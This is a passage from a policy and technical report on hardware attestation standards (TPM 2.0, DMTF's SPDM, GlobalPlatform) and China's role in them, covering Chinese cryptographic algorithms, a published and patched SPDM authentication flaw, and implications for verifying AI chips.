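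The task force identifies Chinese requirements and tries to align GlobalPlatform's technology with them. GlobalPlatform's *China Task Force* singles out the development plans for trusted execution environments as a priority. Huawei can use its position to put Chinese requirements on the agenda, but GlobalPlatform's technical committees write the specifications.

Huawei can join the committees because its device subsidiary in Dongguan is a full member. Six of the 35 full members are Chinese organisations, including a cryptology institute in Shanghai and a UnionPay company. None of the 11 directors listed in the 2026 report represents a Chinese organisation. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi and the chip designers Unisoc and Goodix are observers, so they cannot take part in the committees.

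No Chinese accelerator specialist is on GlobalPlatform's membership list, but neither are Nvidia and AMD. The organisation's focus on phones and cards explains this better than politics does. That focus may be widening, as GlobalPlatform's committee on trusted execution environments, chaired by a Qualcomm engineer, plans to do more work on attestation for AI. In 2026, GlobalPlatform also launched Pavona, an open-source collection of security components for chips whose intended uses include AI infrastructure. The founding members it names include Tenstorrent and Meta but not Huawei.

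### Who did the work

Drafting a specification takes an engineer's time, not just a membership fee. The acknowledgements in SPDM versions 1.2.1 and 1.4.0 name three people from Alibaba and three from Lenovo, but nobody from Huawei, H3C, IEIT Systems, xFusion or Loongson. Version 1.4.0 includes the post-quantum cryptography that DMTF announced in 2025, so Chinese companies helped with recent work on the protocol as well as earlier versions.

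Alibaba is the most interesting company for AI chips because it designs accelerators, builds data centres around them and rents out the computing power, and it could use attestation at every stage. Lenovo mostly has to make other companies' components work in its servers. Acknowledgements do not show which sections people worked on or how much they wrote, and they may leave out someone who raised an important objection in a meeting.

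The credits are also weak evidence of whether companies used the standards exemption in the export rules. Alibaba and Lenovo have no confirmed Entity List entry, so US engineers could work with them on SPDM without it. An acknowledgement of Huawei or Loongson would have been better evidence that companies were using the exemption.

Huawei has a stronger record at the IETF, where people write documents as individuals and their employers appear beside their names. Wei Pan of Huawei co-wrote the IETF's attestation architecture with four others, including engineers from Microsoft and Intel. The document defines the architecture's roles and vocabulary, and was published in 2023, nearly four years after Commerce listed Huawei.

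Co-authoring the architecture matters more for a shared reporting system than holding a board seat, because the architecture allows different raw reports to lead to comparable results. But Pan's co-authorship is not evidence that Huawei's accelerators follow the architecture.

TCG's annual awards are a rough measure of recent work. Trusted Computing Group's *Celebrating member excellence at our annual awards ceremony* (2026) names 11 winners for 2025 and gives employers for ten of them, none of which is a Chinese company. Infineon's Ga-Wai Chin won a leadership award partly for editing a specification that lets a host communicate with a TPM through an SPDM secure session. Guy Fedorkow of HPE won another, partly for leading a white paper on attestation and bringing in the IETF to keep the two organisations aligned.

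Awards are an imperfect measure of contribution, because TCG's board and other members nominate the winners, which favours people they already know, and a single year's results may be unrepresentative. Still, the absence of Chinese companies among the winners is consistent with the SPDM acknowledgements. Huawei is prominent in these bodies but has not received comparable credit for the documents most relevant to accelerators.

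Code contributions are harder to attribute to companies. DMTF maintains libspdm, an open-source library that companies can use to add SPDM to their products. No contribution to it by a Chinese company is confirmed. Software repositories record the account that submitted a change, but this may be a personal account and often does not identify an employer. A contributor's Chinese name does not show that they work for a Chinese company, because US companies also employ engineers in China.

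Huawei has published related open-source code under its own control, the Kunpeng Security Libraries, named after its server processors. The Trusted Computing Group carried news of the libraries. Outsiders can inspect and reuse the code, and it may help customers who buy Kunpeng servers. It does less for compatibility with Western devices than a contribution to libspdm would, because other companies have no particular reason to adopt a library designed for Huawei's processors.

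### Seats and influence

Some US politicians see Chinese participation in standards bodies as a threat. In a September 2025 letter to Futurewei, Huawei's US research arm, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) accused the company of the "capture of critical standards organizations" to promote authoritarian control of the internet. To go from attending a standards body to capturing it, a company would have to be able to pass or block proposals against other members' wishes, or control the drafting so closely that they had little real choice.

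The attestation bodies show little sign of this. Huawei has no seat on DMTF's board, and it had one of the ten seats on the Confidential Computing Consortium's board. At GlobalPlatform it leads a regional group that advises on requirements. The Chinese members of DMTF would be heavily outnumbered even if they always voted together, which is doubtful because Huawei, H3C, IEIT Systems, xFusion and Lenovo compete to sell servers.

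Formal votes do not capture every kind of influence. A persuasive engineer can change a protocol long before anyone votes, and a large customer can affect what suppliers propose. Meeting minutes and successive drafts would be better evidence, but standards bodies often restrict them to members. From the public record, it is easier to rule out that Huawei dominates these organisations than to establish how much influence it has.

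A company's absence may also mean little, since Biren, for example, could build SPDM into an accelerator without joining DMTF. Influence over drafts matters most when a company needs something the existing standard lacks, such as support for a national cryptographic algorithm or a way to report an unusual chip design. A company that only needs its device to respond to a host's SPDM requests may lose very little by not joining.

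## How China came to accept an international TPM standard

In 2015, China approved the international standard for TPM 2.0, the current version of TCG's security module. Eight years earlier, it had published specifications for its own rival module. TPM 2.0 lets chips that follow the same specification use different cryptographic algorithms, including Chinese ones, which made the standard easier for China to accept. But China kept its own module and tests, and still updates the standards for them.

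### China's own module

China issued specifications for the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) in December 2007. In a leaked diplomatic cable, US Embassy Beijing (2008) described it as a domestic equivalent of the TPM. A later Chinese standard, *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020), defines the TCM as a hardware module that performs cryptographic operations for a computer and has protected storage. It uses China's national algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. This cryptography was the most obvious difference between the TCM and the TPM, which do much the same job.

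The TCM was part of a wider effort to control encryption. China had restricted the production, sale and use of encryption products since 1999. In 2003 it tried to make Chinese algorithms mandatory for Wi-Fi through a standard called WAPI, but suspended the plan indefinitely after strong foreign resistance. China also sought international approval for WAPI, but ISO members rejected it. Some of them complained of intense lobbying during the five-month ballot, according to InformationWeek.

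By 2008, China was planning compulsory testing for 13 categories of security products. US companies warned that this could force them to develop separate product lines for China. But the director of China's encryption authority told US officials that the products could use publicly available foreign algorithms if they passed its tests, which would include a source code review. The authority thus seemed to care about approving the cryptography at least as much as about who had invented it.

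### The first ISO standard

ISO and IEC published TPM 1.2, the previous version of the module, as ISO/IEC 11889 in May 2009. There is no confirmed record of how China voted or of any reasons it gave. The Trusted Computing Group's announcement (2009) does not break down the ballot by country.

China had a plausible reason to object. According to *SvTPM* (2019), a paper on TPMs for cloud computing, TPM 1.2 supports only the SHA-1 hash and RSA signatures. A chip that followed the standard could therefore not sign its reports with China's SM2 algorithm. This possible motive does not show how China voted.

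ISO's approval mattered because of trade law. World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. *The Rise of China in Technology Standards*, a paper published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that the United States counts standards from industry bodies as international, while China counts only those from formal intergovernmental bodies, among which the paper includes ISO. Once ISO had published the TPM standard, foreign companies had a stronger argument against any Chinese rule that required the TCM instead. The argument was far from decisive, because the trade rules allow exceptions for security and national conditions. When the paper appeared, only one dispute over standards, about the labelling of sardines, had gone to arbitration.

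TCG also tried to win support inside China. It held a conference in Beijing on May 7, 2009, according to Renmin University of China's *Professor Shi Delivered a Speech* (2009). That December it set up the Greater China Regional Forum for members in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The forum was to define the region's requirements and contribute technical input to standards (Trusted Computing Group, 2009). Members could hold discussions in Chinese and in their own time zones. The forum gave Chinese companies a regular way to ask for changes, though it was not a special concession to China, since TCG had created a similar one for Japan a year earlier.

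### One set of commands, different algorithms

TPM 2.0, which TCG released in 2014, treats the choice of algorithm as a setting. Commands and responses refer to each algorithm by a numeric identifier. *SvTPM* explains that a TPM can therefore adopt algorithms such as SM2, SM3 and SM4 without changing the specification's overall design.

Suppose a server in Chicago and another in Shanghai both ask their TPMs for a signed report on their firmware. Each sends the same command, which contains a nonce and specifies the measurements to report and the signing key. The Chicago TPM hashes with SHA-256 and signs with RSA, while the Shanghai TPM uses SM3 and SM2. Their responses have the same structure and include identifiers for the algorithms used, so the same management software can work with both chips.

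Checking the reports is harder, because a verifier without SM2 can read the Shanghai report and identify the required algorithm but cannot check the signature. Even a verifier that supports SM2 needs a trust anchor for the chip's manufacturer. It also needs separate reference values, because SM3 and SHA-256 produce different hashes of identical firmware. Replaceable algorithms thus let both sides use a common protocol while each decides whose cryptography and certificates to accept.

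This political compromise required little of either government. China could approve the specification without giving up its algorithms, and US companies could support it without using Chinese cryptography in products for other markets. Neither side had to agree that the other's algorithms were secure. According to ISO, the TPM standard's scope excludes cryptographic analysis and advice on which algorithms suit which uses.

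There were also good technical reasons for the change. In a statement that TCG republished as *TCG Member Microsoft Comments on Recent ISO/IEC Approval for TPM 2.0* (2015), Microsoft said that replaceable algorithms would make migration easier if one proved to have a major weakness. It added that TPM 2.0 could support more publicly available algorithms "based on market requirements", a phrase broad enough to cover demand from China. TCG says it used the same flexibility in 2026 to add ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. SPDM also lets devices choose among algorithms. TCG would probably have wanted replaceable algorithms even if China had never developed the TCM.

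### The 2015 ballot

China voted for TPM 2.0. The Trusted Computing Group (2015) announced the result on June 29, 2015, and named 23 countries that had approved the standard, including China, Russia and the United States. The group had an interest in presenting the result favourably, and its announcement does not list any countries that objected or abstained. Still, China could easily have corrected a false claim about its vote.

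The announcement gives no reason for China's vote, so the role of the Chinese algorithms is an inference, but a later change to the specification supports that inference. In 2020, the Trusted Computing Group said that its latest draft supported encryption and decryption with SM2. The group had added these functions in response to feedback from the 2015 ISO process, and based them on a proposal from members of the Greater China forum. This is the best evidence that the forum influenced the text, though the change came five years after the vote.

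Germany was the more vocal critic. Its standards body, DIN (2014), requested the proposal's withdrawal in comments on the draft. DIN objected that a computer's owner could not fully control or switch off a TPM 2.0, and feared that German government systems might end up under "alien control". It also argued that the fast-track procedure TCG had used left too little time to consider countries' concerns. Germany is not on TCG's list of approving countries.

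DIN also complained about the flexibility that made room for Chinese algorithms. Many more kinds of TPM could conform to the new specification, so conformance guaranteed less about any one of them. Many commands were optional, and the specification set no minimum length for RSA keys. DIN suggested adding detailed profiles for particular types of computer, with stronger guarantees. The criticism is fair, because two chips can both comply with TPM 2.0 and have no signature algorithm in common. A buyer therefore also has to know which profile each chip follows.

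### Chips and certificates

Nations Technologies (also known as Nationz) is the clearest example of a Chinese company making TPM 2.0 chips. One of its product directors spoke about support for the SM algorithms in TPM 2.0 at a Beijing conference in May 2016, according to the agenda in Trusted Computing Group's *2016 International Trusted Computing and Cloud Security Summit* (2016). Nations Technologies also developed the NS350, a TPM chip sold under the NSING brand. The software company wolfSSL supports the NS350 and an older NSING chip, the Z32H330TC, according to its *wolfTPM supports NSING Technologies NS350*.

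France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified the NS350 on October 5, 2024, according to its *NS350 v30 (TPM Firmware 30.30.9220.9488)* (2024). The following March, ANSSI (2025) issued a replacement certificate that is valid until October 2029. A French laboratory, Thales/CNES, tested the chip under the Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products. The chip passed at level EAL4+ against a standard set of requirements for TPMs in PCs.

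A Chinese chipmaker can therefore get a European certificate for a product built to a TCG specification, but the certificate is weaker evidence about Chinese algorithms. TCG's rules for PC TPMs require widely used international algorithms such as RSA and SHA-256, and make many others optional. The *Security Target for NS350 v30*, which defines what the laboratory evaluated, covers the chip's hardware and firmware but not its packaging. It is unconfirmed whether the evaluation included the Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4. No public figures show how many TPM 2.0 chips with Chinese algorithms have shipped, or how many customers use those algorithms.

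The certificate doesn't oblige Chinese officials to accept the French laboratory's work. China has its own conformance tests for the TCM, which the encryption authority issued as *GM/T 0013-2012* (State Cryptography Management, 2012). At the 2008 talks, a US official suggested that the two countries discuss the role of the arrangement under which governments recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates. His Chinese counterpart replied that China's requirements already drew on the same international standards in many ways.

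The ISO standard describes how a TPM should work but excludes any required level of security assurance, so a country can vote for it and still require its own laboratories to test every chip. The TPM case is therefore good evidence that China and the United States can share a specification, but it is not an example of either accepting the other's certificates.

### China's separate standards

China has continued to develop the TCM since the 2015 vote. It updated the module's interface standard in 2020 and a related standard on trusted computing platforms in 2023 (*GM/T 0011-2023*).

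China also has a more ambitious design, the Trusted Platform Control Module (TPCM). A TPM records the measurements that a computer's firmware and software send it. A TPCM is designed to start before the main processor, check the first firmware itself and stop the computer from starting if the check fails. The national standard for it, *GB/T 40650-2021* (2021), is in force but formally only recommended. In July 2025, China's standards administration issued a plan to revise another recommended standard, on trusted computing platforms for servers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standardisation Administration's national standard on information security technology* (2025). This work matters more for AI than the PC standards do, because accelerators usually run in servers.

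A recommended standard can become compulsory in practice if another rule requires companies to follow it. This nearly happened to foreign makers of office devices. In 2023, they opposed a draft that would have made them replace the TPM with the TCM in medium- and high-level products, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. They argued that the change would cost too much. The final standard, GB/T 29244-2024, made the TCM optional.

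China's vote for TPM 2.0 did not prevent the proposal eight years later. Foreign companies had to argue the point again for a particular type of product, and this time they succeeded. Accelerator makers should expect something similar, because even if China approved an international attestation standard, a later procurement or security rule could still require a Chinese module or algorithm.

### What remains of the joint work

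Relations between TCG and China's standards committees were closest soon after the vote. In May 2016, TCG held a summit in Beijing with TC260, China's national committee for information security standards. The Trusted Computing Group (2016) said its Greater China forum had been working with Chinese companies and academics to meet global and domestic requirements. The speakers included engineers from Huawei and Inspur alongside others from Microsoft and AMD. Another speaker described using TPM 2.0 in NeoKylin, a Chinese operating system, so interest in the TPM extended beyond foreign companies that wanted to sell in China.

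TCG and TC260 held a second summit at Peking University in April 2017, which the Trusted Computing Group (2017) called an annual event. No later joint summit is confirmed. The forum's list of events, which TCG published, includes several Chinese security conferences after 2017, the last in 2022. The list may be incomplete, and the pandemic would account for some of the gap. TCG still listed a Greater China work group in 2026, but it is unclear how active the group is or whether it works with TC260.

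Cooperation through ISO has lasted longer. TCG said in 2020 that it planned to submit an updated TPM 2.0 specification, including the new SM2 functions, near the end of that year. ISO did not register the draft of a new edition until July 21, 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 11889-1* (2026), a record kept by the Serbian standards institute. Until ISO publishes it, the 2015 edition remains the international standard. China's vote on the new edition will help show whether it still supports a shared specification now that Huawei and Inspur are on the Entity List.

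### Why accelerators are harder

A TPM is often a separate chip, so a PC maker can fit one supplier's module for most customers and another's for China without redesigning the main processor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that such modules are relatively small and simple, which makes hidden vulnerabilities less likely. Their separation from the main processor also makes it harder to steal their keys through flaws in that processor.

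For an accelerator to report on its own firmware, it needs a built-in root of trust. Customers can't replace that root of trust with a module from their own country, whether they are Chinese buyers of Nvidia GPUs or American buyers of Huawei Ascends. They could add a separate security chip to the server, but if the accelerator gave that chip a false measurement, the chip would put a valid signature on a false report.

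Adding an algorithm is also harder. A manufacturer can support SM2 in the firmware that answers a host's requests, but the accelerator's first start-up code is in read-only memory, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. If that code checks signatures or derives keys with a fixed algorithm, replacing the algorithm requires a new version of the chip. A design that must satisfy both Chinese and American rules would need to support both sets of algorithms from the start.

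The commercial incentives are weaker for accelerators too. Foreign companies wanted to sell PCs in China, so they had a reason to support a specification that could accommodate Chinese rules. US export controls restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China, which reduces the reward for adding Chinese algorithms to them. Chinese accelerator makers may see little reason to meet American requirements if they sell few chips in the United States.

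A TPM usually protects its owner's computer or network, and China could approve the standard without relying on any report from an American chip. Governments that used attestation to verify an agreement on AI would face a problem that the TPM negotiators never had to solve, because each government would have to rely on reports from chips that the other side's companies had designed, in data centres that the other side controlled.

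## What the SPDM specification fixes, and its Chinese algorithms

Like TPM 2.0, DMTF's SPDM uses one set of messages that can carry either Chinese or Western cryptography. A Chinese accelerator could sign its reports with SM2 and an American one with a US-standardised algorithm, and a host that supported both algorithms could query both devices in the same way. But DMTF specifies the format of a device's answers much more tightly than their meaning, and it makes every message that carries evidence optional.

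The newest confirmed version of the specification is 1.4.0, which DMTF published in May 2025.

### An exchange, message by message

Suppose that a server (the requester) has just started and wants to check its accelerator (the responder).

The server first requests a list of the SPDM versions that the accelerator supports. It always sends this request in the version 1.0 format so that any device can read it, and it should then select the newest version that both sides support. A server with version 1.4 can work with an accelerator that has only 1.2 if the server's maker has kept support for the older version, but the two are then limited to what version 1.2 offers.

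Next, the server requests the accelerator's capabilities, and the accelerator returns a set of flags. One flag indicates whether the accelerator can report measurements and, if so, whether it can sign them. Another indicates whether it can take fresh measurements on request. Without that ability, the accelerator may return values it computed at its last reset, so the flag shows the server in advance how old the evidence could be.

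The server then lists the cryptographic algorithms it supports. The accelerator picks one for each purpose, such as signing or hashing, and both sides use the chosen algorithms for the rest of the connection.

At this point, the accelerator has not signed any messages, so the server cannot detect whether an attacker on the link has deleted the strongest algorithms from its list to force a weaker choice. SPDM addresses this risk later by having the accelerator sign data that includes the opening messages.

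To identify the device, the server requests hashes of the accelerator's certificate chains. If a hash matches one from an earlier connection, the server can skip downloading the chain, which may be large. Otherwise it fetches the chain and checks it against a trust anchor. A valid chain shows that a certificate authority has vouched for a public key, but not that the accelerator holds the matching private key, because anyone can copy a certificate.

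To get that proof, the server sends a challenge containing a nonce. The accelerator adds its own nonce and signs a hash of the transcript, which is the record of the relevant messages since the version request. The signature therefore covers the versions, capabilities and algorithms as well as the challenge. If an attacker had shortened the server's list of algorithms, the two sides would have different transcripts and the signature check would fail. The server's nonce guards against replay, and the accelerator's nonce stops a malicious server from choosing exactly what the accelerator signs.

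The server can now request measurements. If it wants a signed answer, it sends another nonce, and the accelerator signs the measurement requests and responses together with the opening negotiation. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key reported these values after receiving the nonce, and that nobody changed them in transit. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2023) note in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* that the specification recommends at least one challenge before the server relies on measurements.

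The two components can also set up an encrypted session. They agree on secret keys, and the accelerator signs the transcript of that exchange so the server can verify which device is at the other end. A server can start a session directly after the opening negotiation. In the usual certificate-based exchange, the accelerator has to prove its identity, but the server has to do so only if the accelerator requests it.

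SPDM requires only the opening negotiation and some basic error handling. Certificates, challenges, measurements and sessions are optional, so a chip could comply with SPDM without being able to prove its identity or report its firmware. A promise of "SPDM support" therefore doesn't guarantee signed measurements or a certificate chain, and a customer who wants attestation should ask the chipmaker for both.

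### What a measurement contains

An accelerator returns its measurements in blocks. Each block has an index number, a code for the measurement format, a length and the measurement itself. The format code leaves room for several measurement specifications, but version 1.4.0 defines only DMTF's own. In that format, the device labels each value with a type and indicates whether the value is a hash or raw data. The main types are:

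| Type | What the value describes |
|---|---|
| Immutable ROM | Start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture |
| Mutable firmware | Code that the maker can update |
| Hardware configuration | Hardware settings, including some debug settings |
| Firmware configuration | Settings that affect how the firmware runs |
| Firmware version | The maker's version number |
| Security version | A number the maker raises to mark security-relevant updates |
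| Device mode | Whether the device is in normal operation, under debugging or in another special state |
| Hash-extended measurement | A single hash that sums up a series of entries in a log |
| Manifest | A longer description of the device, in free or structured form |

DMTF defines the measurement labels, and each maker decides what to report under them. For example, one company could return a single firmware hash for a whole accelerator card, while another could divide its firmware among six blocks. A server could identify all seven values as firmware measurements, but without the makers' documentation it couldn't determine which program each hash covered or whether a company had omitted any programs. Cremers and colleagues note that a measurement could contain a hash of the device's state, a software version or the result of any other function the maker chooses.

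Security version numbers are no easier to compare, because each company would keep its own count. Huawei firmware with a security version of 7 would not necessarily be safer than Nvidia firmware with a security version of 5. The number is useful only for checking whether a device has fallen behind its own maker's updates.

Device mode is the value most likely to mean the same thing on every chip. DMTF defines an invasive debug mode as one that might let someone read or change firmware, hardware or settings that can access the device's security keys, and it advises against trusting a device in that mode. If a Chinese and an American accelerator both reported that invasive debugging was active, a verifier could reject both for the same reason without knowing anything about their firmware.

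None of these standard types records what the accelerator has computed, which many proposals for international agreements on AI would require. A chipmaker could add this information in a manifest or in the vendor-defined messages that SPDM allows, but other companies would again need the chipmaker's documentation. Report formats above SPDM could fill some of this gap.

### SM2, SM3 and SM4

For almost every cryptographic task in SPDM, an accelerator can use a Chinese national algorithm:

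| Task | Chinese option | Other options | Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | SM2 | RSA, ECDSA, EdDSA | GB/T 32918 |
| Hashing messages and firmware | SM3 | SHA-2, SHA-3 | GB/T 32905 |
| Agreeing on session keys | SM2 key exchange | Diffie-Hellman, including versions on US-standardised curves | GB/T 32918 |
| Encrypting a session | SM4 | AES, ChaCha20 | GB/T 32907 |

The negotiation rules treat these options alike. No algorithm on the list is compulsory, so a device that supports only the Chinese ones can still comply with SPDM. This matters because Chinese rules can require national algorithms in some government and other sensitive systems.

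DMTF relies on China's national standards to define the algorithms, including all five parts of GB/T 32918 for SM2. A US company that adds SM2 to its SPDM software therefore has to follow a Chinese technical standard. DMTF cites the 2016 editions, and under its rules for dated references, only those editions apply. If China revised SM2, the revision would not become part of SPDM until DMTF updated the reference.

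SPDM also draws on earlier work on TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group had already included Chinese algorithms in its algorithm registry, and DMTF followed that registry's names for SM2 and SM3.

DMTF probably added the Chinese algorithms in version 1.2, which it published in November 2021, more than two years after the US Commerce Department put Huawei and Hygon on the Entity List. If so, that would be evidence that the listings did not stop a US-based standards body from accommodating Chinese cryptography. It would be weaker evidence about who asked for the change, because any company that sells servers in China could have wanted it.

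An SM2 signature consists of two 32-byte numbers, 64 bytes in total. ECDSA, a widely used Western algorithm, produces 96-byte signatures on the P-384 curve, where each number is 48 bytes, and 64-byte signatures on the smaller P-256 curve. The length therefore depends on the size of the curve, and a server has to rely on the earlier negotiation to identify the algorithm. The extra 32 bytes of a P-384 signature make little practical difference to an accelerator. The larger curve gives a greater margin against known attacks by ordinary computers, but signature size doesn't indicate whether SM2 has a hidden weakness.

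The ISO/IEC edition of SPDM may have more influence in China than DMTF's own, but it is unclear which version of the protocol the ISO/IEC edition contains or how China voted on it.

### One host and three accelerators

Suppose that a cloud company tests three accelerators in the same server. The Western accelerator signs with ECDSA on P-384 and hashes with SHA-384. The Chinese accelerator supports only SM2, SM3 and SM4. The dual accelerator supports both sets. The outcome depends on the software in the server:

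| Server's algorithms | Western accelerator | Chinese accelerator | Dual accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western only | Works with P-384 | No common algorithms | Works with P-384 |
| Chinese only | No common algorithms | Works with SM2 | Works with SM2 |
| Both | Works with P-384 | Works with SM2 | Works, and the accelerator chooses |

If the Chinese accelerator is in a server that supports only Western algorithms, the two can still agree on a version and exchange capabilities. The server then offers P-384 and SHA-384, and the accelerator replies with zeros in the relevant fields to indicate that it has selected neither. It should answer the server's later requests with an error, though it may still perform functions that need no negotiated cryptography. This exchange shows that the accelerator supports SPDM, but it gives the server no signed evidence of the accelerator's identity or firmware.

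The server may be able to find out why the negotiation failed. Under version 1.4.0, it can request a full list of the accelerator's algorithms and capabilities, if the accelerator offers this option and both sides can exchange large messages. The list would show that the accelerator needs SM2, and the operator could then look for software that supports it.

Adding SM2 to the server is probably the cheapest solution. The server only has to check SM2 signatures, which it can do in software, whereas the accelerator may depend on algorithms built into its read-only memory. A cloud company could therefore make one server work with all three accelerators even if neither chipmaker changed its hardware.

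If the server and the dual accelerator support both sets of algorithms, the accelerator chooses between them. DMTF leaves the criteria to the maker, so a Chinese company could program its chip to prefer SM2 and an American company could do the reverse. But the server can control the result by offering only one set.

The server could obtain two signed reports from the dual accelerator. It would first offer only P-384 and collect the measurements, then restart with a new version request and offer only SM2. An American verifier could check one report and a Chinese verifier the other. To confirm that both reports came from the same chip, the verifiers would also need certificates linking the P-384 and SM2 keys to the same hardware, for example through a serial number.

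The dual accelerator can keep its different certificates in SPDM's slots, each of which can hold one complete chain. A device that doesn't group its slots can have up to eight. The chipmaker normally fills the first, and a server maker or customer can fill others later if the device allows it. The accelerator returns hashes only for chains whose keys match the algorithm it has agreed on with the server, such as P-384 or SM2. Version 1.4.0 of SPDM also allows slots to be grouped into banks, so a chipmaker could keep one bank for each algorithm.

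Several certificate chains can cover the same key. An American and a Chinese certificate authority could each issue a chain for the accelerator's P-384 key, and each country's verifiers could use the chain that leads to their own trust anchor. This would solve the problem of storing two endorsements, but one of the authorities would still have to be willing to endorse a chip designed in the other country.

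The dual accelerator needs at least two key pairs, one for P-384 and one for SM2. SPDM also has an optional feature that lets a device hold several key pairs for the same algorithm. The accelerator could then use one SM2 key for challenges and another for measurements, so someone who stole the challenge key could not use it to forge measurements. The accelerator can support both countries' algorithms without this feature.

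The accelerator states which hash it uses for firmware measurements, instead of selecting one from a list the server offers. The dual accelerator could therefore sign with P-384 but report its firmware as SM3 hashes. A server without SM3 could still check the signature and compare the hashes with the maker's SM3 reference values, because it only has to see whether two values match. But it would need SM3 to check a hash-extended measurement against its log, because it would have to repeat the hashing. Raw values, such as a plain version number, avoid this problem.

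### Post-quantum algorithms

Version 1.4.0 added three algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, all standardised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Devices can sign with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA and agree on session keys with ML-KEM. The specification includes no Chinese equivalents of these algorithms.

This gap may exist only because DMTF had no finished Chinese national standards to cite. China began seeking proposals for its own next generation of algorithms in February 2025, three months before DMTF published version 1.4.0.

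The absence still matters for a Chinese chipmaker designing an accelerator that will be used for many years. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break SM2, a national algorithm, while ML-DSA would protect against quantum computers but might not satisfy a Chinese rule that required national algorithms. The chipmaker cannot combine the two in one SPDM connection, because version 1.4.0 permits only one signature algorithm at a time.

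Post-quantum signatures are also much larger than SM2 signatures, which are 64 bytes. ML-DSA signatures range from 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, and SLH-DSA signatures from 7,856 to 49,856 bytes. SPDM can split long messages into pieces, so a device with a small buffer may still be able to send them, but supporting the larger messages complicates the design.

There are two ways to add Chinese post-quantum algorithms later. DMTF could assign them places in its main list, which has unused space. Alternatively, another standards body could number them in its own registry, and devices could negotiate them through SPDM's fields for "extended" algorithms. DMTF has not defined any algorithms for these fields. The second route might not require DMTF to approve each algorithm, but the registry would have to be one that SPDM recognises. This route would be useful only if server and accelerator makers adopted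 the same numbers.

### What formal analysis found

Researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security found a serious security flaw in SPDM. They used Tamarin, a program that takes a mathematical model of a protocol and searches for an attack or a proof that the model has a given security property. Their models assumed an attacker could read, block, alter and insert any message between the two components.

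Cremers and colleagues presented their first analysis of SPDM in 2023, covering version 1.2.1. Until then, the only public security analysis had been a three-page section on threats in a DMTF white paper. SPDM was too complex to analyse as a whole, so they built four models. One covered attestation, and the other three covered sessions based on certificates, on public keys the devices already know, and on a secret key they already share. The main security properties held in each model.

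But real devices can support several of these modes at once, so the researchers combined them in a model with 71 rules for how a device could move from one step to the next. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) reports that they expected to confirm the protocol's security, but Tamarin found an attack that let someone with no secret key pose as a trusted requester.

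The attack depends on a switch between modes. Suppose an attacker wants an accelerator to accept a rogue host as one that already shares a secret key with it:

1. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode, in which the accelerator does not necessarily ask the host to prove its identity. The two sides agree on temporary keys in the normal way.
2. The attacker then sends the final request from the shared-secret mode, protected with those temporary keys.
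3. The accelerator checks the request with the same keys and accepts it. In the shared-secret mode, passing this check is supposed to prove that the host knows the secret, so the accelerator treats the attacker as a trusted host.

The accelerator made this mistake because it did not track which mode the session began in. Cremers and colleagues reproduced the attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference code, and found that releases from December 2021 to January 2023 were vulnerable. A separate implementation in the programming language Rust also had the flaw. DMTF registered the flaw as a critical vulnerability, with a severity score of 9 out of 10.

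The repair is a simple check that requires the device to record whether a session began with a shared secret and reject a final request that belongs to another mode. DMTF released a patch for its code about two months after receiving the report and added the check to the specification. With the repair in the combined model, Tamarin proved that a host could authenticate the device, that measurements arrived unaltered and that the keys from the initial exchange stayed secret. It also proved that both sides could authenticate each other in all three session modes.

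The attack was serious, but it only let a false host deceive a device that supported both certificates and shared secrets. It could not be used to forge an accelerator's report, because disguising a banned or modified chip would require a device to deceive the host. For attestation, the proof that measurements arrive unaltered matters more than the attack.

That proof covers only measurements in transit, so it cannot rule out an accelerator that falsifies measurements of its own firmware. Tamarin treats the cryptographic algorithms as perfect, so the result does not show that SM2 or ECDSA is the better choice. The researchers studied version 1.2, before DMTF added post-quantum algorithms and support for multiple keys. Their discovery is a good reason not to assume that new features are safe in combination just because the older parts were.

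The researchers also described several weaknesses in the design that remained in late 2024:

- DMTF places few restrictions on vendor-defined requests, and a badly designed one could undermine most of the protocol's guarantees.
- The specification does not make clear exactly what the two sides should have authenticated by the end of an exchange.
- Devices may keep certificates from earlier connections. Since a certificate need not contain a device identifier, one device could sometimes pose as another, and a stored certificate may expire without anyone noticing.
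- SPDM does not explicitly label keys by purpose. It keeps them distinct through differences in the transcripts, which works but makes the protocol harder to analyse.

Vendor-defined requests are the biggest concern for a system that includes both Chinese and Western accelerators. The standard measurements show little about how a chip has been used, so chipmakers would be tempted to add their own messages to report it. Each addition would need its own security analysis, because the proofs for standard SPDM would not cover it.

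### From the text to a working chip

DMTF's *libspdm* page lists support for every minor version from 1.0 to 1.4, so a chip with this code may still use an old version. Older versions remain relevant, since DMTF issued corrections to versions 1.2 and 1.3 in October 2025, five months after it published 1.4.0.

The reference code can also lag behind the specifications. Its feature list stops at version 1.2.0 of the companion standard for encrypted messages, but DMTF's *All Published Versions of dsp0277* shows that versions 1.3.0 and 2.0.0 came out in December 2025. The feature list may itself be out of date.

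The specification includes SM2, but that doesn't show that any accelerator uses it. To show that, a chipmaker would have to document the algorithms and measurements its product supports, or someone would have to connect the chip to a host and record its responses.

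## From a device's answer to a report anyone can read

An accelerator sends its SPDM answer only to the server that asked for it. A verifier elsewhere needs someone to forward the answer, explain what each measurement represents and supply the expected values. The IETF, the Trusted Computing Group and the Open Compute Project have written standards for these jobs, and a Chinese chipmaker could implement most of them from public documents. But the standards leave each maker a lot of freedom, and none of them defines a way to report how much computation a chip has done.

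### Getting the answer out of the server

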